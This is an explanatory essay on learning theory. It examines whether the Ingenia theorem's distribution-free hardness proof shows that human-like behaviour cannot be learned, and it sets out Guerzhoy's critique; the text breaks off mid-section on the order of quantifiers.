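# Do learning-hardness proofs that cover every data distribution apply to learning from human data?

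## What does a proof that something cannot be learned say?

Computational learning theory is the branch of computer science that studies which rules a computer can learn from examples and how much data and computing time it needs. Some of its theorems show that no fast algorithm can learn every rule of a certain kind, though they usually rely on an unproved but widely believed assumption. In 2024, van Rooij and colleagues used one such result about artificial intelligence, the Ingenia theorem, to argue that no efficient procedure can produce a human-like program from samples of human behaviour. Critics replied that the theorem covers a far wider range of data than humans produce. Judging this dispute takes some ideas from learning theory and from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require.

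### Examples, rules and distributions

Suppose a spam filter has a list of 100 words and records which of them occur in each incoming message. The input is then a string of 100 ones and zeros, one for each word. The correct output is 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail. An example is one input together with its correct output, and the target function is the rule that assigns the correct output to every input. A learner is an algorithm that is not given the target function. It takes in examples and produces its own rule, called the hypothesis, which the filter then uses to sort new mail.

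The input distribution gives the probability of each input, regardless of whether it is spam. The data distribution, written D, gives the probability of each pair of input and correct output. If a single target function labels all the mail, the input distribution and the target function together determine D. In real mail, people disagree about what counts as spam, so the same input can appear with either output. D can represent this disagreement, but a target function can't because it gives each input only one output.

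How good a hypothesis is depends on the input distribution. A law office and a teenager may agree entirely on what spam is but receive very different mail. A hypothesis that mishandles the word "invoice" will do badly on the law office's mail and rarely err on the teenager's.

### Valiant's model

The standard definition of successful learning comes from the computer scientist Leslie Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), and it makes two allowances. The hypothesis may be slightly wrong, because some messages are so rare that the learner will never see any like them. The learner may also occasionally fail altogether, because a random sample of examples can be very unrepresentative. These allowances gave the definition its later name, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning.

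In the modern form that Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, sets out, one first names a class of possible target functions. An algorithm learns the class if, for every target function f in it, every input distribution, and every error tolerance ε and failure tolerance δ between 0 and 1, it outputs with probability at least 1 − δ a hypothesis h such that

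$$\Pr[h(x) \neq f(x)] \leq \varepsilon .$$

Here x is a fresh input from the same distribution that supplied the examples. With ε and δ both at 0.01, at least 99 training runs in 100 must yield a filter that missorts no more than 1 per cent of the mail. (Valiant used one number for both tolerances, and remarked that two would be more precise.)

In this model, an algorithm must succeed on every input distribution. Valiant took the frequencies of the examples to be "determined arbitrarily by nature", and theorists call the model distribution-free. The same algorithm has to work for the law office's mailbox, the teenager's, and one that no person has ever owned, in which every message contains at least 98 of the 100 words. What it learns from one mailbox need not apply to another, because training and testing always use the same distribution. Servedio compares this to an animal that has learned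 which plants to eat in the savannah, and whose knowledge may be useless in a rain forest. He justifies requiring success on every distribution by saying that we may know little about the settings in which a learner will have to work. Theorists also study a weaker requirement, distribution-specific learning, in which the algorithm need only succeed on a named input distribution, such as the uniform one, where all inputs are equally likely.

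### Few examples, much computing

How many examples does a learner need? Suppose it chooses from a finite set H of candidate rules and always outputs one that fits every example so far. Call a rule bad if its error exceeds ε. A bad rule has a chance below 1 − ε of fitting one random example, and so a chance below $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$, of fitting m independent ones. H contains at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them survives is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the bound in Servedio's survey:

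$$m = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln |H| + \ln \frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

In the filter example, the candidates could be conjunctions, rules such as "contains *prize* and *transfer* but not *invoice*". Each of the 100 words must be present, must be absent, or does not matter, which makes 3^100 rules, about 5 × 10^47. The formula uses the logarithm of that number, so about 11,450 messages are enough when both tolerances are 0.01. The formula does not include the input distribution, so the same number of messages is enough for any mailbox.

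Finding a conjunction that fits is also easy and takes only one pass through the examples. The learner starts with a rule that contains every possible condition (each word both present and absent) and, for each spam message, removes the conditions that the message violates. The remaining rule still includes every condition of the true rule, so it never marks legitimate mail as spam. It also correctly marks all the spam in the sample, because any condition those messages violated has been removed.

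If we widen the candidates to every rule that a program of a million bits can express, the formula gives about 69 million messages, which is a large but feasible number. The hard part is finding the program, because trying them all means going through 2^1,000,000 candidates, a number with more than 300,000 digits. Servedio makes the more general point that polynomially many examples are enough to learn even the class of all Boolean circuits of polynomial size (networks of and, or and not gates, which can carry out any quick computation on inputs of fixed length), but the algorithm that does it takes exponential time.

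Infinite sets of rules need a measure other than |H|. For example, a filter might score each message and reject those above some threshold, and there are infinitely many possible thresholds. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues showed that distribution-free learning then requires a finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. For thresholds the dimension is 1, since no threshold rejects the lower of two scores and accepts the higher.

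So a lack of data seldom prevents learning rules with reasonably short descriptions, and the dispute over learning from human behaviour is about computing time.

### Polynomial time and NP-hardness

Complexity theorists call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size n of the input, such as n², and they call a problem intractable if no such algorithm solves it. An n² algorithm takes 10,000 steps on an input of size 100. An algorithm that needs 2^n steps would take about 40 trillion years on the same input at a billion steps a second. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, compares this gap to the one between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book. He concedes that an algorithm with $1.00000001^n$ steps would beat one with $n^{10000}$ in practice. The distinction is still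 useful because such algorithms rarely arise, and polynomial-time algorithms have mostly turned out to be fast enough to use.

P is the class of problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems whose solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time, even if finding them is hard. For example, a completed Sudoku grid is easy to check. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a procedure that quickly rewrites any instance of A as an instance of B, so that a fast solver for B would also solve A quickly. If every problem in NP reduces to B, then B is NP-hard, and a fast algorithm for B could be used to solve every problem in NP quickly.

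Nobody has proved that P differs from NP, though *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that most computer scientists believe it. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI proved a related algebraic conjecture, and Aaronson then put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96 per cent in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Servedio explains that hardly any hardness result in learning theory would hold without this assumption. If P equalled NP, a fast algorithm could find a rule that fits the examples for any reasonable class, and by the formula above that would be enough to learn the class.

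However, an NP-hard problem does not necessarily require exponential time. For decades many theorists relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a formula built from three-variable clauses. The hypothesis states that the time needed grows like $2^{cn}$, where n is the number of variables and c is a fixed number above zero. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n, and OpenAI refuted it as well. There has been no practical gain so far. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory. Some hardness-of-learning results assumed the hypothesis and have lost that premise, but results that assume only P ≠ NP are unaffected.

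### A reduction, step by step

Servedio's survey includes a reduction short enough to follow in full, with the spam filter as the example. The target functions are now rules of the form "pattern 1 or pattern 2 or pattern 3", where each pattern is a conjunction, and the learner must give its answer in the same form. The reduction starts from the NP-hard problem of three-colouring, which is to paint each node of a network in one of three colours so that no link joins two nodes of the same colour.

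The proof turns any network with 100 nodes into a set of labelled messages. Each node is matched to its own word on the list and gets a message, labelled spam, that contains every word except that one. Each link gets a message, labelled legitimate, that lacks only the two words at its ends. Some three-pattern rule fits all these messages exactly when the network has a three-colouring.

If there is a colouring, we can build the red pattern by requiring every word whose node is not red, and build the other two patterns in the same way. The spam message for a red node lacks only that node's word, which the red pattern does not require, so the message matches. A legitimate message lacks two words whose nodes differ in colour. Each pattern requires at least one of those words, so none matches.

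Conversely, if a rule fits, we can colour each node by the first pattern that its spam message matches. If two linked nodes had the same colour, their messages would match the same pattern. Each message has a word that the other lacks, so the pattern can't require either word to be present or absent. It would then also match the message that lacks both words, which a rule that fits must let through. So linked nodes always have different colours.

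Now run the learner on a mailbox in which these messages, and no others, turn up equally often. Set ε below one divided by their number, so that a single mistake would already be too many. If the network has a colouring, the learner will very probably find a rule that fits. If it has none, no such rule exists, and checking the output against the messages exposes the failure. An efficient learner would thus be an efficient method for three-colouring, and through it for every problem in NP. (The method involves random draws, so strictly the assumption is that even randomised algorithms cannot solve NP-hard problems quickly.)

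The result is narrower than "three-pattern rules cannot be learned". If the learner may state its answer in another form, as a list of conditions that must all hold, each an "or" of up to three simple tests, Valiant's 1984 paper gives a polynomial-time algorithm. The messages in the proof's mailbox contain 98 or 99 of the 100 words, in a pattern copied from a network. Nobody receives such mail, and the proof can use it only because the definition requires the learner to succeed on every input distribution. A filter that sorted all the mail people actually send but failed on this mailbox would not contradict the theorem.

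### Worst cases, average cases and bias

NP-hardness is a form of worst-case hardness, meaning that every efficient algorithm fails on at least some instances, which may be rare or artificial. Average-case hardness is stronger, because it means that every efficient algorithm fails on a substantial share of the instances drawn from a stated distribution. The choice of distribution matters. Finding a factor of a random whole number is easy half the time, because half of all whole numbers are even, but nobody has published a fast method for factoring the product of two large random primes on ordinary computers. Cryptographers need average-case hardness, because a code that is hard to break only in rare cases would leave most messages unprotected.

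Learning theorists need it too when they want to rule out every form of answer. Valiant noticed that a good cipher provides a rule that cannot be learned. Anyone with the key can compute the rule quickly, but an attacker cannot even approximate it after seeing many encrypted messages, including ones he chose.

In learning, an "instance" is a whole mailbox (a data distribution), not a single message, because the tolerance ε already averages over the messages in a mailbox. Worst-case hardness means that each efficient learner misses the required standard on some mailbox, perhaps a different one for each learner. It doesn't determine how the learner does on other mailboxes. Lance Fortnow allows for good performance on these in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), where he writes that P ≠ NP could coexist with neural networks that work fine on the problems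 people care about.

Which mailboxes a learner handles well depends on its inductive bias, which is whatever makes it choose some rules over others that fit the same data. Every learner needs one, because after 11,450 messages nearly all of the 2^100 possible inputs remain unseen, and for each of these, some rules that fit the past messages perfectly classify it as spam and others that fit equally well classify it as legitimate. The striking-out procedure considers only conjunctions, which works very well if the true rule is a conjunction but may do very badly otherwise. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, gives the example of convolutional networks, image-recognition systems whose built-in structure is thought to suit natural images particularly well. He grants that a comparable bias for human behaviour in general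 may never be found, but points out that nobody has proved that finding one is impossible.

A hardness theorem rules out a single efficient learner that handles every case in a set. The larger the set, the easier such a theorem is to prove, and the less it shows about any particular member. The Ingenia theorem covers a very large set, of which human data are one member or a small family of members. Are human data among the cases on which efficient learners must fail?

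## Which proof says that human-like behaviour cannot be learned?

The Ingenia theorem comes from *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), by van Rooij, Guest and colleagues. They dispute the claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with human-level ability in every domain, is inevitable and close. For the sake of argument, they accept computationalism, the view that cognition is a form of computation, but deny that this makes a human-like program feasible to build.

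### Dr. Ingenia's task

The argument starts with a fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build human-like AI by machine learning. Ingenia can repeatedly sample from a distribution D, which describes what people do in different situations. Each example pairs a situation with a behaviour, such as a chess position with a move or a question with an answer. Ingenia must use these examples to produce a program that behaves roughly as people do. If computationalism is true, at least one such program exists, because a program could carry out the same computation that goes on in people.

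The authors give Ingenia five advantages over real engineers:

- (a) Ingenia can sample at random and without bias.
- (b) The data contain no noise or errors.
- (c) Ingenia may use any method, including machine learning methods that nobody has invented yet.
- (d) The program need only match human behaviour slightly better than chance, and the method need only produce such a program with a small probability.
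- (e) A program that meets this standard definitely exists.

Real engineers mostly train on text and images scraped from the internet, with much of the context missing. The paper therefore argues that if Ingenia's task is intractable, the real task must be at least as hard. It grants Ingenia cleaner data, a free choice of methods and a low pass mark, but does not narrow the range of distributions that a method has to handle.

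### The formal problem

In the formal version, a situation s is a string of n bits and a behaviour is a string of m bits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the subset that people might display in s. Ingenia writes programs in a language that can express at least simple neural networks, logical circuits or equivalent devices. A whole number K limits the length of the program, much as computer memory would.

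AI-by-Learning is then the following problem. Given K and a way of sampling from D, find a program of length at most K for an algorithm A that, with probability at least δ(n) over the random draw of the samples, satisfies

$$\Pr_{s \sim \mathcal{D}_n}[A(s) \in B_s] \geq \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n).$$

The left side is the probability that A responds to a fresh situation with an acceptable behaviour. The fraction on the right is the probability that a program picking behaviours at random does so. If there are 1,024 possible behaviours and 4 are acceptable in each situation, random picking succeeds 0.39 per cent of the time, and A's success rate has to exceed that by ε(n).

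Both ε(n) and δ(n) must be "non-negligible", which means at least 1/n^d for some fixed d once n is large. With d = 2 and situations of 1,000 bits, the method needs an edge of only one in a million, and it needs to achieve that in only one training run in a million. Here ε and δ measure how much success is required, whereas in Valiant's model they measured how much failure was allowed.

The proof also assumes that every candidate program runs in polynomial time. Without this assumption, the task could be infeasible simply because the programs were too slow to run, which is unrelated to learning.

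### Perfect-vs-Chance

To show that AI-by-Learning is intractable, the authors use a second problem, which they call Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver gets a whole number k and a way to sample from a distribution D over pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit. The solver also gets a promise that one of two cases holds:

1. Some efficient program M of size at most k always gives the right bit, so that $\Pr[M(x) = y] = 1$.
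2. Every program M of size at most k does almost no better than tossing a coin, so that $\Pr[M(x) = y] \leq 1/2 + 1/2^{n^{1-\delta}}$.

The solver must say which case holds. The δ in the second case is any constant between 0 and 1 and has nothing to do with δ(n). If it is one half and n is 10,000, the best program of the permitted size has an edge of at most 1/2^100, far too small for anyone to detect by sampling. (Guerzhoy gives the edge as 1/2^n when he restates the problem. That is smaller still, but either version is negligible, which is all the proof needs.)

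Telling a perfect pattern from no pattern at all is harder than it may seem. A solver who has looked at a million pairs without finding a pattern cannot conclude that there is none, because the number of programs of size k grows exponentially with k. The paper calls the problem "somewhat unnatural", with no special connection to human cognition, and uses it because Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is NP-hard.

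### From a learner to a solver

Suppose that some learner solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time. The proof uses it to build a fast solver for Perfect-vs-Chance.

The following procedure uses the learner to decide any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance. It treats the strings x as situations and the bits 0 and 1 as the two possible behaviours, and sets K equal to k. It runs the learner on samples from the instance's distribution to get a program, then counts how often that program gives the right bit on fresh samples. It repeats this many times and keeps the most accurate program. If that program does clearly better than chance, the procedure answers "case 1", and otherwise it answers "case 2".

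In case 1, a perfect program of the permitted size exists, so the learner must beat chance in at least a fraction δ(n) of its runs. If that fraction is 1%, the probability that 1,000 runs all fail is about 1 in 23,000. If the learner's edge is one percentage point, a million fresh samples for each program are plenty to tell it from luck. The numbers of runs and samples needed grow only polynomially with n, because δ(n) and ε(n) are non-negligible.

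In case 2, the learner has nothing to find, so any program it outputs within the size limit will score about one half, and the test will show this. The solver therefore gives the right answer with high probability in both cases, and it runs in polynomial time. Every problem in NP would then have a fast randomised algorithm. The Ingenia theorem is that if no such algorithm exists, neither does the learner.

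The proof stops being about human behaviour when it replaces situations and behaviours with strings x and bits y. D was the distribution of what people do, but it becomes any distribution over bit strings that satisfies the promise. The learner has to handle every such distribution because the formal problem specifies only "a way of sampling from a distribution". Guerzhoy's main criticism is that D changes its meaning at this step.

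### A puzzle hidden in the data

Hirahara (2022) builds the hard distributions in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* from a puzzle about groups. For example, a bank might have a rule about which groups of officers may open the vault. The rule uses only "and" and "or", so a permitted group stays permitted when more officers join it. The puzzle is to find the smallest permitted group. With four officers and the rule "(1 or 2) and (2 or 3) and (3 or 4)", no officer can open the vault alone, but officers 2 and 3 can open it together. For large banks with complicated rules, finding the smallest group, or even one close to the smallest, is NP-hard.

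Hirahara uses secret sharing to turn the puzzle into data. This cryptographic technique divides a secret into pieces so that permitted groups can recover it and all other groups learn nothing about it. In the four-officer bank, suppose the secret is a single random bit y. The first two pieces are independent random bits, and the third is chosen so that the number of ones among the three pieces is odd exactly when y is 1. Officers 1 and 2 both get the first piece, officers 2 and 3 the second, and officers 3 and 4 the third. Anyone who lacks even one of the pieces has no information about y.

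Each officer also has a long random key, which stays the same across all examples. For each new example, the procedure picks a fresh secret, divides it, and encrypts each officer's pieces with that officer's key. The input x is the full list of encrypted pieces, and the correct output is y.

Suppose each key is 1,000 bits long. A program of a little over 2,000 bits can hold the keys of officers 2 and 3, so it can decrypt their pieces and give the right answer every time. A program that can hold only one key can read at most two of the three pieces, so it is right half the time. Random keys cannot be compressed, and Hirahara's main technical step shows that a short program cannot avoid this limit by storing a little information about many keys. The length of the shortest program that predicts y therefore depends on the size of the smallest permitted group. Anyone who could quickly tell whether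 a short program fits the data could also solve the puzzle.

The result depends on the limit on program size, because a program that contained every officer's key would predict y perfectly even in case 2. Hirahara points out that Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous linear equations, easily finds a rule that fits the data. This works because y is always a parity function of x, meaning it depends only on whether the number of ones in a certain set of input bits is odd. The NP-hard part is deciding whether a rule that fits can be compressed into a short program.

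Under Hirahara's theorem, a learner with slightly more memory would still fail. If s is the size of the program in case 1, then in case 2 even programs of size s·n^ε do no better than chance, where ε shrinks slowly as n grows. But a parity function on n bits takes only about n bits to write down, one per input bit to record whether that bit counts. A learner that could output programs somewhat longer than a single input would therefore succeed on all of Hirahara's distributions.

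That makes the theorem less relevant to real AI systems, whose programs are usually much longer than the description of one situation. Van Rooij and colleagues mention neural networks with tens of millions of parameters. They also say that Ingenia can buy more memory and face the problem again with a larger K. But more memory makes Hirahara's instances easier if the situations stay the same size.

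The Ingenia theorem still holds as stated, because AI-by-Learning includes cases where K is small. Hardness results without this limit on program size, such as Valiant's argument from ciphers, need stronger assumptions than P ≠ NP. Hirahara explains that proving NP-hardness without the limit is an open problem with known obstacles.

### AGI and "decoys"

Van Rooij and colleagues draw two main conclusions from the theorem. The first is that AGI is not inevitable. They argue that a search is bound to succeed in practice only if there is an efficient procedure guaranteed to find the thing if it exists, and that the theorem rules out such a procedure for human-like AI. They call it "astronomically unlikely" that a system built in the next few decades will resemble a human mind, or even one substantial part of it such as language or perception.

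They also reject the idea of building the parts separately. If engineers could efficiently build and join the parts, they could efficiently build the whole, which would contradict the theorem.

The second conclusion concerns systems that already exist. Engineers built them in limited time, so their methods cannot have solved an intractable problem. The authors infer that these systems do not capture human behaviour "even approximately" and are wrong in exponentially many situations. They call such systems "decoys", which look human until someone tests them rigorously. They particularly worry that psychologists will use decoys as models of the mind or as substitutes for human participants. They still want psychologists to use ideas from computer science to formulate and test theories, but they oppose "makeism", their name for the belief that we can build cognition and that building it is enough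 to explain it.

The inference about existing systems goes well beyond the theorem, since the distribution on which a method fails might be one of Hirahara's encrypted vaults. The low pass mark is also a problem for the paper's argument. Suppose the situations are questions and the behaviours are answers a few hundred bits long. Nearly all strings of that length are gibberish, so random picking almost never produces an acceptable answer, and the chatbots of 2024 did far better than that on ordinary questions. The paper accepts that learning may be feasible for "trivially simple situations" but says that it cannot scale up to situations of real-world complexity. To show this for human behaviour, the paper would need to prove that human data become hard to learn as situations become more complex, and the theorem does not prove that.

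These claims date from 2024, and van Rooij and Guest have kept to their position since. In 2026, Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI* quoted van Rooij as saying that training can never bring AI systems to human-level cognition, and that even astronomical resources would not get them close. This goes further than the 2024 paper, which treats human-like AI as possible in principle but says that learning it would take an infeasible amount of resources.

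## Does the proof concern human behaviour or any behaviour at all?

Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto argues that the proof concerns any behaviour at all, and so does not establish what van Rooij and colleagues set out to prove. He accepts Hirahara's result but objects that the symbol D has one meaning in the description of Dr. Ingenia's task and another in the proof. He first made the objection in November 2024, and *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem, published his paper in 2026.

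### Two meanings of D

Van Rooij and colleagues introduce the distribution D as a description of what people do. They assume that a computational process generates it, namely the cognition of one person or a finite group. But in the proof, D comes from an arbitrary instance of Perfect-vs-Chance, so it can be any samplable distribution (one from which an efficient program can draw examples) that satisfies the problem's promise. Guerzhoy quotes the paper's appendix, which requires the learner to succeed "regardless of the distribution".

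Suppose that D means human behaviour throughout. Then the learner that the proof assumes is guaranteed to work only on human data. Given enough chess moves, conversations and so on, it finds a program that imitates people slightly better than chance. The proof runs this learner on data from one of Hirahara's encrypted vaults. In case 1, where a short program predicts every bit, the proof works only if the learner finds a program that at least beats chance. The guarantee doesn't cover this, because the vault is not human behaviour. The learner may return a useless program on every run, and the procedure would then wrongly answer "case 2". So a learner for human behaviour need not yield a solver for Perfect-vs-Chance, and it could exist without contradicting Hirahara's results. Guerzhoy adds that if such a learner exists, it probably works on human data and not on arbitrary data.

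If D means any samplable distribution, Guerzhoy agrees that the proof can go through, but says that "AI-by-Learning" is the wrong name for the problem, which is the general one of learning a rule from examples. The theorem would show only that no efficient method learns every rule that is quick to compute, which theorists have known since Valiant's 1984 paper. Guerzhoy repeats the point in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), a workshop paper that sorts arguments about the limits of language models. He writes that van Rooij and colleagues proved that some functions with samplable data are unlearnable for such systems, under standard assumptions.

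The theorem goes slightly further than Valiant's argument from ciphers because it needs a weaker assumption. But this improvement comes from Hirahara's work and depends on the limit on program length. It is no more specific to human behaviour than Valiant's argument was.

### Replacing people with pictures

A simple way to find out whether a proof uses any facts about its subject is to change the subject and see whether a step breaks. Guerzhoy tries this with ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that people have sorted into categories. Let a situation be a photograph, and let a behaviour be the name of its category. No step breaks, because the proof replaces both with strings of bits before it does anything else. Learning to classify ImageNet photographs would therefore be intractable. Yet Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained a neural network to do it in 2012. (Van Rooij and colleagues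 cite the same network, as an example of how large AI models can be.)

A defender could reply that ImageNet is a single collection of fixed size, whereas intractability concerns how the required resources grow as situations become more complex. The 2024 paper allows that learning may succeed when situations are simple. One success in 2012 does not show how those resources grow as the pictures get larger and more varied.

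This reply does not work for a much simpler task, such as answering "yes" if a grey image's average brightness is above 128 and "no" otherwise. Computers usually store the brightness of each point in such an image as a whole number from 0 for black to 255 for white. A learner can compute each example's average and look for a threshold that separates the "yes" images from the "no" images. With 256 whole-number thresholds to choose from, the formula in Servedio's survey gives about 1,015 examples when both tolerances are 0.01. That number does not depend on image size, and the computing time grows only in proportion to the number of points in the image.

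The brightness task also has all five advantages that van Rooij and colleagues give Ingenia, including random samples and the certainty that a good program exists. The same proof shows that the formal problem, which we can call "Brightness-by-Learning", is intractable.

Guerzhoy concludes from the ImageNet case that the proof is incorrect. It is more accurate to say that the proof is correct for the formal problem, but that this problem is mistakenly treated as the problem of learning human behaviour (or brightness). The learner in the example succeeds because its designer knew to compute average brightness. Nobody knows anything comparable about human behaviour as a whole, so it may still be very hard to learn, but we can't find out whether it is from a proof that applies equally well to average brightness.

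### Why the easier conditions do not give a lower bound

Van Rooij and colleagues say that their idealised conditions give a reliable "lower-bound" on the difficulty of the real task, since real engineers work under worse conditions than Ingenia. Guerzhoy does not discuss this argument, but it fails if he is right about D.

The argument works only if Ingenia's task is no harder than the real one in any respect. Let H be the set of distributions that human behaviour might follow, and let S be the set of all samplable distributions for which a short, efficient program meets the pass mark. If van Rooij and colleagues are right that human cognition is a computation of this kind, H is part of S. A learner that succeeds on everything in S then also succeeds on everything in H, but a learner that succeeds on H may fail elsewhere in S. Replacing H with S therefore cannot make the task easier and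 may make it harder.

The five advantages make each distribution easier to learn, but the larger set means the learner must handle more distributions. Whether the task becomes easier or harder overall depends on which effect is larger, and the 2024 paper does not compare them. In the brightness example, the larger set matters more, since a thousand images are enough for the real task while the "idealised" one is intractable. To get a valid lower bound, the authors would have had to relax the other conditions but keep the human distributions.

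The fifth advantage, the promise that a good program exists, narrows the set of distributions somewhat by excluding data in which no permitted program can find a pattern. But it does not exclude Hirahara's vaults in case 1, which the proof relies on, because each vault has a short program that is right every time.

### Defining "human-like"

Guerzhoy thinks that someone could try to reduce a known hard problem to the learning of real human behaviour, though he makes no claim that this would succeed. Such a reduction would have to turn every instance of the hard problem into data that people could have produced. To prove that it does, we would need a mathematical definition of what people do, which the 2024 paper describes only informally. Guerzhoy allows that one might be able to check the reduction empirically instead. He also notes that we can rule out many distributions in advance as impossible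 or unlikely, since chess moves, for example, have to obey the rules and natural images have a hierarchical structure.

The 2024 paper's best answer is that the proof doesn't need a detailed definition of human behaviour. Whatever people do, a computational process generates it, it can be sampled, and some program of limited length reproduces it. The theorem covers every distribution with these properties.

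That answer would work for a positive theorem. A proof that one efficient learner succeeds on all such distributions would apply to people however we define their behaviour. But the Ingenia theorem is negative. It shows that every efficient learner fails on at least one of these distributions. Average brightness and the vaults both fit the description. Human behaviour fits it too, but we can't tell from that alone which of the two it resembles.

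Guerzhoy also considers the reply that human behaviour is "almost" arbitrary, and rejects it because human behaviour is highly structured. That reason is not sufficient, because Hirahara's data are highly structured too. The correct output in a vault is always a parity function of the input, and in case 1 a short program computes it. Structure makes learning easier only if an efficient learner can find and use it. Guerzhoy's examples therefore show that human data are not arbitrary, but not that they are easy to learn from.

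His 2026 paper mentions one possible definition for language, an extended version of the Turing test in which a system counts as human-level if people, including experts, could not distinguish its language from human language in any context. He expects some sceptics to reject this definition. It also wouldn't be enough for a reduction, which would need to reproduce how often different situations arise and how people respond to them. The test gives a standard for judging a finished system but specifies neither of these.

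### Finding a part of human behaviour that is hard

Perhaps a proof could avoid defining all of human behaviour by focusing on a hard part of it. Van Rooij and colleagues write that people can apply arbitrary beliefs to arbitrary new problems, and that a person with pen and paper can in principle compute anything computable. If so, human data might include the inputs and outputs of algorithms that no efficient learner could reconstruct.

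Guerzhoy doubts that people can carry out arbitrary algorithms in their heads, because working memory is limited and they would often have to write down intermediate steps. Learning may become easier if the data include these steps, and the task may become unnatural if they don't. His example is a one-time pad, a secret random string that two people use once to encrypt a message. Nobody can learn to predict the encrypted text without the pad, but he doesn't find that failure interesting.

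He also suggests that the algorithms people carry out may all be known, or close to known ones. If the training data contained Python code for every such algorithm, the learning problem would very probably be tractable. He acknowledges that nobody has written code that produces human-like behaviour in general, or shown that such code can be written.

The 2024 paper's promise that a good program exists partly answers the one-time pad example. With a fresh pad for every message, no program predicts the enciphered text better than chance, so the example falls outside AI-by-Learning. A better example for the defenders would be a clerk who enciphers every message with the same secret key. A short program that contains the key reproduces the clerk's output exactly, so the promise holds, but if the cipher is secure, no efficient learner can predict the output from samples. Guerzhoy accepts that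 less extreme cases than the one-time pad might be different, but says that someone has to make the argument.

The example of the clerk does show that some human behaviour is unlearnable, if secure ciphers exist. One difficulty with using this to repair the theorem is that a second person without the key would also fail to learn the clerk's behaviour. We would not call that person less than human, so it is hard to see why the same failure should count against a machine.

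The other difficulty is that AI-by-Learning requires only that the program beat chance on average over all situations drawn from D. Suppose that 1 per cent of the situations involve the clerk, and that a program gets all of these wrong but behaves acceptably in half of the others. It succeeds in 49.5 per cent of situations overall, which is far above chance if acceptable behaviours are a tiny fraction of the possible ones. For the theorem to hold on such data, nearly all the situations would have to be hard. The breadth of human behaviour therefore helps Ingenia, because success in any common kind of situation may be enough to beat chance overall.

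The proof could instead require success in every domain separately, which is arguably what "general" intelligence means. It would then lose the low pass mark, one of the advantages its lower-bound argument relies on. It would also have to meet Guerzhoy's condition for such a repair, which is to show that the unlearnable part of human behaviour is of interest in itself.

### Allowing for inductive bias

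A further obstacle is that a learner may have an inductive bias that happens to suit human behaviour. Guerzhoy introduces this obstacle through the "no free lunch" theorems. According to lecture notes from the University of British Columbia, these theorems show that no learning algorithm always works, because each one fails on at least one distribution. On inputs outside the sample, any predictor is right for as many possible distributions as it is wrong. But for any particular computable function, a good model exists. Guerzhoy argues that a proof about human behaviour would probably have to deal with learners whose bias suits that behaviour, although he concedes that bias is not directly an issue in the 2024 paper. He also follows the philosopher David Hume in treating the success of learning from experience as a contingent fact about the universe, so proving that such learning must fail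 would require evidence about the universe we live in.

The 2024 paper has a reasonable answer to the point about the "no free lunch" theorems. Those theorems depend on including rules with no pattern, where past examples carry no information about new ones. The promise of a short, efficient program excludes such rules. A learner with unlimited computing time could solve AI-by-Learning from a manageable number of examples, so the Ingenia theorem is about computing time, which the "no free lunch" theorems do not address.

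However, bias also affects computing time. In the brightness example, it reduced the search to 256 candidates. Van Rooij and colleagues let Ingenia use any method, present or future, which accounts for every possible bias in the formal problem, where a single method has to work on all the distributions. Valiant's model has the same feature. Hirahara and Nanashima describe it in *On Worst-Case Learning in Relativized Heuristica* as two worst-case requirements, one on the functions and one on the distributions. But an engineer who wants to imitate people can choose a bias for that purpose and ignore how it performs on encrypted vaults. The theorem does not rule out such a method.

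### Replies

As of early December 2026, van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to Guerzhoy, and nobody else seems to have defended the reduction against him in print. Van Rooij and Guest still treat the theorem as established in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where they write that the sun will die out before machine learning produces AGI.

Someone might reply with an argument from that article. Van Rooij and Guest say that existing computational models of capacities such as planning or reasoning are either tractable but restricted to a narrow range of inputs, or general but intractable. This would be a serious obstacle to human-like AI if it held for every possible model, but it describes only the models that researchers have analysed so far. It also concerns the computation needed to run a model, whereas AI-by-Learning concerns the computation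 needed to find one, and the 2024 proof allows every candidate program to run quickly.

Guerzhoy does not claim that human data are learnable. He says he has not proved the opposite of the theorem's headline claim, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable. In his 2026 paper, he credits them with stating their argument formally, because this made it possible to find the flaw. He also argues separately from the physical origins of human language, but his objection to the proof does not depend on that argument.

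## Why is a single fixed distribution trivially learnable?

Guerzhoy writes that van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that no efficient method can learn from the distribution of human behaviour itself. Taken literally, this claim is impossible to prove, because any single distribution with a fixed target function of reasonable length has an efficient learner that needs no examples.

### The order of the quantifiers

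It is easy to confuse the claim that one learner succeeds on every distribution with the claim that every distribution has some learner that succeeds on it. A building may have a master key that opens every door, or it may only have a key for each door. Logicians write ∃ for "there is" and ∀ for "for every". If L stands for an efficient learner and D for a data distribution, a master key means that

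$$\exists L\ \forall D:\ L \text{ succeeds on } D,$$

and a key for each door means that

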